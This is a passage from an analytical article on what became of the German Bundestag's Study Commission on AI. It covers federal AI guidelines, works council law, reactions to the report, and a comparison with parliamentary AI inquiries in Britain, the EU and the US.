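On 27 March 2025 the government published guidelines for AI in the federal administration. It describes them as recommendations for responsible use, and several ministries have added their own instructions. The federal academy for public administration offers courses on AI. Staff need these courses because the Act requires authorities to ensure that employees understand the systems they work with.

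The advice centre, BeKI, had a budget of 2.4 million euros in 2025, and the government proposed the same amount for 2026. For comparison, in 2024 the government provided about 9.5 million euros for a separate competence centre at the Bundesdruckerei, the federal printing company, which built AI prototypes for ministries.

BeKI's tasks have narrowed. In 2023 its working title was "advice and evaluation centre", and the budget still uses this name. In November 2025 the government called it an advice centre and listed its fields as advice, networking, training, knowledge management and coordination. The list left out evaluation, the task closest to the regular checks the Study Commission wanted.

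A planned body to assess algorithms used by the security authorities has progressed even more slowly. The government told the Bundestag in May 2023 that it was moving the project forward but had not finished it, and gave practically the same answer two and a half years later.

The government has therefore largely met the demand for public information, partly met the demand for systematic monitoring, and done least to meet the demand for regular discrimination checks. In its 2025 answer, the government did not connect any of these steps with the Study Commission. It said instead that MaKI was a response to demands from civil society for transparent and ethical use of AI, and that the federal IT Council, which coordinates the ministries' information technology, had commissioned the rules for entries. It did not answer the Left Party's charge about the recommendations.

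#### The Left Party's motions

The Left Party also tried to have the Bundestag adopt its criticism. In a 2023 motion on the AI Act negotiations, it repeated that the government had not applied the Study Commission's recommendations for the public sector. According to the Bundestag committee report, all the other groups voted to reject the motion. One of the rapporteurs was Ronja Kemmer, who had led the CDU/CSU members in the Study Commission. The motion mainly concerned Germany's position in Brussels, so the vote does not show that these groups had abandoned the recommendations.

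The motion of March 2026 was more specific about federal offices. Lemke and colleagues wanted the government to assess the risks of all its AI applications and publish the ratings in a register. They also wanted authorities to know what data a system was trained on, examine that data for discrimination and keep checking the results. This last demand closely resembles the Study Commission's proposal, but the motion does not mention the commission.

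They cited the government's answer of November 2025, which reported that authorities had consistently rated their systems, including chatbots, as low or minimal risk and had not classified some systems at all. The criticism of the chatbot ratings is consistent with the AI Act's transparency duties. But these duties did not apply to chatbots until August 2026, so a low rating in 2025 did not mean that an authority was breaking them.

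In the digital committee's vote on 10 June 2026, CDU/CSU, SPD and AfD rejected the motion, while the Greens and the Left Party supported it, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen* (2026). The SPD argued that a government bill already met the motion's central aims and that EU developments had overtaken it. The AfD feared that the motion would slow competition and innovation. The Greens found it too focused on risks but agreed that the state should set an example with transparent systems and clear risk assessments. The Greens, now in opposition, had voted against the 2023 motion when they were in government.

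The plenary rejected the motion the next day, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Amtliches Protokoll 83. Sitzung des Deutschen Bundestages* (2026). In the same sitting, it adopted the law implementing the AI Act and a resolution asking the government to review how well the Bundesnetzagentur advises the public. The resolution did not call for a compulsory register of the state's own AI.

### Works councils

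A works council (*Betriebsrat*) represents the employees of a private company. The Works Constitution Act gives it the right to be informed about some matters and consulted on others. On a third group of matters, the employer needs the council's agreement, and an arbitration board decides if they cannot agree. The Study Commission asked legislators to update these rights for the introduction and further development of AI systems.

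Less than eight months after the report, in June 2021, the Works Council Modernisation Act took effect. It mentions AI in three places:

- **Experts:** When a works council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, the law treats an outside expert as necessary. The council no longer has to prove that it needs one, but it still has to agree with the employer on details such as the cost.
- **Information:** Employers must inform the works council in good time when they plan working methods and processes, and the law now states that this includes the use of AI.
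- **Staff selection:** Works councils already had a say in guidelines for hiring, transfers and dismissals. They keep it when an AI system draws up the guidelines.

The first two changes help because a works council can't negotiate about a system it has not heard of or does not understand. But the law did not give works councils a general right to block AI. The law also refers to "introduction" and "use", while the Study Commission had included further development. The difference matters for systems that learn, since a supplier can retrain them long after the works council has examined them.

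Works councils get a stronger right from an older rule, which requires employers to obtain their agreement for technical equipment that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Many AI systems fall under this rule, but not all. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting its staff use ChatGPT. The employees used private accounts in a web browser, so the employer could not see what they did there.

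The labour ministry circulated its first draft of the law in December 2020, two months after the Study Commission reported, so the report could have influenced it. But the coalition had other reasons to act. The CDU/CSU and SPD had promised in their 2018 coalition agreement to make it easier to elect works councils, and in its AI strategy of the same year the government had committed to protecting co-determination when companies introduce AI. Trade unions also wanted stronger rights, and one of their officials, Lothar Schröder, sat on the Study Commission. The report and the law could both have taken up the same union demands. The law partly matches the recommendation, but no link between them has been established.

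The Left Party later asked for more than co-determination. In their 2026 motion, Lemke and colleagues wanted the EU to ban AI that assigns work based on employees' behaviour or personal characteristics, or that monitors and rates their performance. The AI Act classes such systems as high-risk but allows them under conditions. The Bundestag rejected the motion.

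## Judgements of the commission and comparison with other parliaments

The Left Party blamed the government for ignoring the Study Commission's recommendations. In 2020, some commentators criticised the report itself, saying that it left hard choices open and that few people would read all of it.

### Reactions to the report

The business associations commented on the day of the handover. Achim Berg, the president of Bitkom, one of whose managers had helped write the report, praised it as a "mammoth work" and a reference work of lasting value. He praised the overview more than any particular proposal. Berg rejected a separate law on AI and wanted rules for high-risk uses to build on each sector's existing law and institutions, much as the Study Commission did. But he wanted to give up data minimisation, the principle of collecting as little personal data as possible, while the Study Commission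 wanted to keep the balance that EU data protection law strikes between data protection and innovation.

The internet industry association eco (2020) warned legislators against "excessively strict up-front regulations". Its chair, Oliver Süme, feared that Germany would otherwise lose out to Asia and the USA. Since the Study Commission wanted requirements only for high-risk applications, the warning is better read as lobbying on the coming EU law than as criticism of the report.

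AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decision-making, was mildly positive about the Study Commission. In *Germany*, a chapter of the organisation's European survey, Well (2020) called it "a good start for policymakers" who wanted a better perspective on the subject. Well was judging the interim results of three project groups, not the final report.

The harshest review, Hoffmann's *Nicht besonders clever* (2020), appeared in the left-wing weekly *Jungle World*. Hoffmann found no convincing answers on AI in journalism. The project group on media had suggested changing competition law and possibly introducing a digital tax to preserve media diversity, but it did not explain what the tax would look like. The SPD had asked for an "Algorithmen-TÜV", an inspection body for algorithms modelled on Germany's vehicle inspections, but the members could not agree on one.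 Hoffmann concluded that none of the project groups had developed concrete measures.

Some of the Study Commission's recommendations are concrete, such as allowing people to release their health data voluntarily and revoke that release later. But many stop short of a decision. For anonymised data, the commission asked only for a review of whether deliberately re-identifying people should be a crime. A government could carry out that recommendation without changing the law.

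The project group on work, education and research justified staying general by arguing that AI develops too fast and has too many uses for detailed rules. According to the Bundestag's *Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2020), the group wanted the state to set the main conditions and enable others to work out the details. This is a fair argument about technical standards, but it does not explain why the members left open two political choices: how many risk classes there should be and who should inspect algorithms.

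Petra Sitte gave a different reason for the Left Party's abstention. In a press release that Hoffmann quotes, she objected that the report defined Europe's development only by its competition with the USA and China and lacked proposals for a European approach based on social and democratic values. The SPD thought it had achieved more. In the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020), René Röspel listed stronger co-determination and more research on the labour market among the recommendations his group had won. He added that the Study Commission had tried to make the debate more factual, because AI frightens many people. A report can do this without changing any law, but nobody appears to have measured whether this one did.

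### Length and dissent

Two members of the commission, Schröder and Röspel, conceded that the report was too long for most readers and that its wealth of information was hard to survey. In November 2020 they published a selection of extracts for trade unionists to quote when lobbying legislators. The full report came out of 94 meetings of the Study Commission and its project groups, and it contains 71 dissenting opinions and six replies to them.

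The report still met most of the demands of Schröder's union, according to his traffic-light table, which marks 15 of the 21 as met, four as partly met and two as not met. The two unmet demands were state-supported part-time work for further training and protection for whistleblowers. Schröder had helped write the report, however, and some of his marks are generous. He marked binding checks green, for example, although the members had not agreed on the inspection body the SPD wanted. The table also covers only the report's recommendations, not what the government did afterwards.

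### Openness

From the start, the members argued about whether to meet in public. Parliamentary television broadcast the opening meeting in autumn 2018, and the Greens wanted every later meeting to be public. Aljoscha Burchardt, a computational linguist whom the FDP had nominated as an expert, disagreed at a conference of computer scientists the next day. FIfF-Kommunikation's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2019) documents the discussion. Burchardt said that politicians sometimes need to admit what they do not know, and that he wanted to speak without his boss watching. He pointed out that nobody sits in when Coca-Cola plans its marketing. The moderator, Constanze Kurz, doubted that one could compare the Bundestag with a company. The Study Commission later held some meetings in public and others in private.

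The Greens' demand had a precedent. From 2010 to 2013 the Bundestag had a study commission on the internet and digital society (the internet commission), of which Kurz had been a member. It broadcast all 20 of its plenary meetings online, although Bundestag committees normally meet in private. Some people had feared that members would stage fights for the cameras and move the real discussion elsewhere. The Bundestag's *Schlussbericht der Enquete-Kommission „Internet und digitale Gesellschaft“* (2013) reports that members concentrated on their work, argued passionately in public and got used to the cameras.

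However, some of them found the closed meetings of the project groups more constructive, and members did the detailed work and formed their opinions in these groups. The experience therefore supports the Greens' view of plenary meetings and Burchardt's view of the smaller groups.

Kurz also asked whether the Study Commission would deal with military research, and Burchardt could not say. The commission eventually did, calling for a worldwide ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

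### Criticism of German AI policy in general

Researchers have criticised the lack of civil society organisations in German AI policy, mainly in the government's AI strategy. In *Towards Civil Strategization of AI in Germany*, Jones (2022) counted the participants in the government's consultations. In 2018, independent civil society groups made up less than ten per cent of the 91 online participants. Only one such group was among the 142 participants invited to the expert meetings. Jones also quotes researchers at the think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, who found that civil society organisations across Europe "are not sufficiently consulted" on AI. None of these findings are evidence against the Study Commission, which belonged to parliament and chose its members differently.

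The government held a second round of expert meetings in June 2020, with 110 participants and more civil society organisations, especially in the group on work and society. The updated strategy in December gave more weight to human-centred AI, which was also the starting point of the Study Commission's report. Jones sees the growing involvement of civil society reflected in the new text. The government therefore had at least one other source for this change, which it had heard from four months before it received the Study Commission's report.

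### The online consultation of 2020

The Study Commission also asked the public for its views. The Bundestag hired two organisations to run the consultation, and they reused the web address of the internet commission's platform. According to Liquid Democracy's *Enquete Commission AI*, the project ran from January to July 2020, and participants could answer the Study Commission's questions and comment on each other's contributions. nexus Institut's *Online participation and focus groups on the results of the Enquete Commission* describes planned focus groups to reach people who were unlikely to take part online, a symposium to present the results, and then an expert report to inform the Study Commission, the Bundestag and the government.

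The two organisations hoped that the public's comments would feed into the recommendations and help shape AI in Germany. Neither names a recommendation that changed as a result or says how many people took part, and no effect on the final text has been established. Three of the six project groups had finished their work months before the platform opened, which limited the public's influence because participants were mostly commenting on existing drafts. The other groups were still writing and could have used the comments more easily.

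The internet commission kept a better record of its public consultation. The Bundestag's 2013 report has a chapter on the consultation, with a separate section on the results for each of the twelve project groups. According to the report, fewer people than expected used the blogs and forums, although almost 7,000 followed the commission on Twitter and users sent in questions at every public hearing. The Bundestag later published a study evaluating the consultation.

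### A question to the European Commission

The Study Commission addressed some of its recommendations to the EU. Shortly after its report appeared, Christine Anderson, a member of the European Parliament for the AfD, submitted a written question about it to the European Commission. *Assessing the German Bundestag committee of inquiry's findings on AI* (Anderson, 2020) asked for the European Commission's assessment of the report and the practical steps it would take to catch up with other parts of the world. The question also covered the Network Enforcement Act, which Anderson described as a basis for censorship, and the use of AI to remove online content.

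Anderson argued that the EU was behind Germany because the European Parliament had set up its own committee on AI only weeks earlier. He overlooked the European Commission's White Paper, which was already eight months old. No reply in which the European Commission assesses the report has been found. Anderson's question shows that the report was known in Brussels, but not that officials there used it.

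### The earlier commission on the internet

The internet commission is the closest comparison, because it worked under the same rules. It had 17 members of the Bundestag and 17 experts, among them programmers, journalists, lawyers, artists and trade unionists. Lothar Schröder sat on both commissions. The government did not have to reply to either report.

The internet commission proposed a permanent Bundestag committee on the internet and digital society, and its chair, Axel E. Fischer, called this one of the most important outcomes of its work. The Bundestag set up its Committee on the Digital Agenda in February 2014, less than a year after the commission's final report. The Greens' complaint that the government had never taken up the commission's recommendations leaves out this result.

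The Greens' statement can be literally true, because it was about the government and the Bundestag creates its own committees. But it is misleading as a judgement of what the internet commission achieved. The commission proposed such a committee to the Bundestag before the Bundestag created it. The Bundestag might have done so anyway, since digital policy was becoming more important, but the proposal's influence is the most likely explanation.

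An earlier study commission helped create the committee whose successor now deals with AI in the Bundestag. The Bundestag did not adopt a proposal by one of the experts, the lawyer Hubertus Gersdorf, that outside experts also sit on the committee as advisers (FIfF-Kommunikation, 2013). The committee consists only of members of parliament, and at first it mostly advised the committees leading on bills. Its role has since grown. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Protokoll der 17. Sitzung* (2022) records a hearing with experts on the draft EU AI Act, and the law implementing the Act went through the committee's successor in 2026.

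### Inquiries in Britain, the EU and the United States

The British, European and American inquiries differed from the Study Commission in their members, their powers and what happened after they reported.

| Inquiry | Members | Did the government have to reply? | Follow-up | One recommendation and its result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet commission, Bundestag (2010–2013) | 17 members of parliament, 17 experts | No | Study of its online consultation | Permanent digital committee: created in 2014 |
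| Select Committee on AI, House of Lords (2017–2018) | 13 members of the House | Yes, by convention within two months | Second report in 2020 and a second government reply | New definition of autonomous weapons: refused |
| Special committee on AI, European Parliament (2020–2022) | 33 members of parliament | Yes, the European Commission had agreed to respond within three months | Parliament adopted the report as a resolution | No result traced to a single recommendation |
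| National Security Commission on AI, United States (2018–2021) | 15 appointees, none a sitting member of Congress | No | Several rounds of recommendations; a private successor body | Task force on shared computing for researchers: created by law |

The AI committee of the House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the British parliament, heard outside experts as witnesses but did not make them members. It published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* in April 2018, and the government replied that June. The committee had asked the government to align its definition of autonomous weapons with those of other countries, but the Ministry of Defence answered that it had no plans to do so.

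In December 2020 another Lords committee reviewed progress and warned against complacency. It called for a five-year national AI strategy, and the government published a ten-year one in September 2021. The government's AI Council had also asked for a strategy in January 2021, so the Lords were not the only possible source of the idea.

The European Parliament's special committee could not amend legislation. Parliament adopted the committee's final report as a resolution in May 2022, more than a year after the European Commission had proposed the AI Act, so the report cannot have prompted the law. The committee's chair, Dragoş Tudorache, became one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act. He could bring what he had learned into the negotiations, an opportunity no member of the German Study Commission had.

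Congress created the US commission by law, but it was not a parliamentary committee. Leading members of congressional committees chose 12 of its 15 members, and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the other three. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and its members included senior managers from Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These companies had an interest in larger public AI budgets, and the final report proposed 40 billion dollars in spending. The commission's openness was also disputed. A privacy organisation sued, and in June 2020 a federal court ordered the commission to hold open meetings and release its records.

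The US commission's recommendations had the best-documented results. The commission sent Congress a first set in March 2020, a year before its final report, and Congress put most of them into the annual defence law for 2021. One was to set up a task force to plan shared computing resources for AI researchers. The task force reported in January 2023, and a pilot project began a year later. But by December 2024, Congress and the executive had carried out only about a fifth of all the commission's recommendations.

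### Does a duty to reply make a difference?

These cases do not suggest that a duty to reply leads governments to adopt more recommendations. The US administration had no such duty, yet Congress turned many early proposals into law. The British government had to reply, but it refused the proposals. The European Parliament's committee reported after the main legislative proposal had already been made.

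Whether a commission's proposals reached people who could act on them in time explains the differences better. The US commission gave draft legal text to the people who had appointed its members, in time for Congress's annual defence bill. The internet commission asked the Bundestag for something it could do alone. The Study Commission on AI reported less than a year before an election, and many of its proposals needed action from ministries, the federal states or the EU. Four foreign and earlier inquiries are too few to separate these causes, and the US commission also benefited from broad political support for competing with China.

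A government's duty to reply to recommendations makes it easier to trace what became of them. The British government's reasons for refusing to change its definition of autonomous weapons are public, whereas the German government never published a response to each of the Study Commission's recommendations. However, the German government did have to answer the Greens' written question of April 2020, and its answer assessed none of the proposals. To be useful, a duty to reply would have to require a separate response to each recommendation, with a reason for every refusal.

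German parliaments continue to set up study commissions. The state parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia now has one on AI in public administration and society. The evidence it received includes *Unverhältnismäßige KI* (2026), a statement from the Weizenbaum Institute, a publicly funded research institute.
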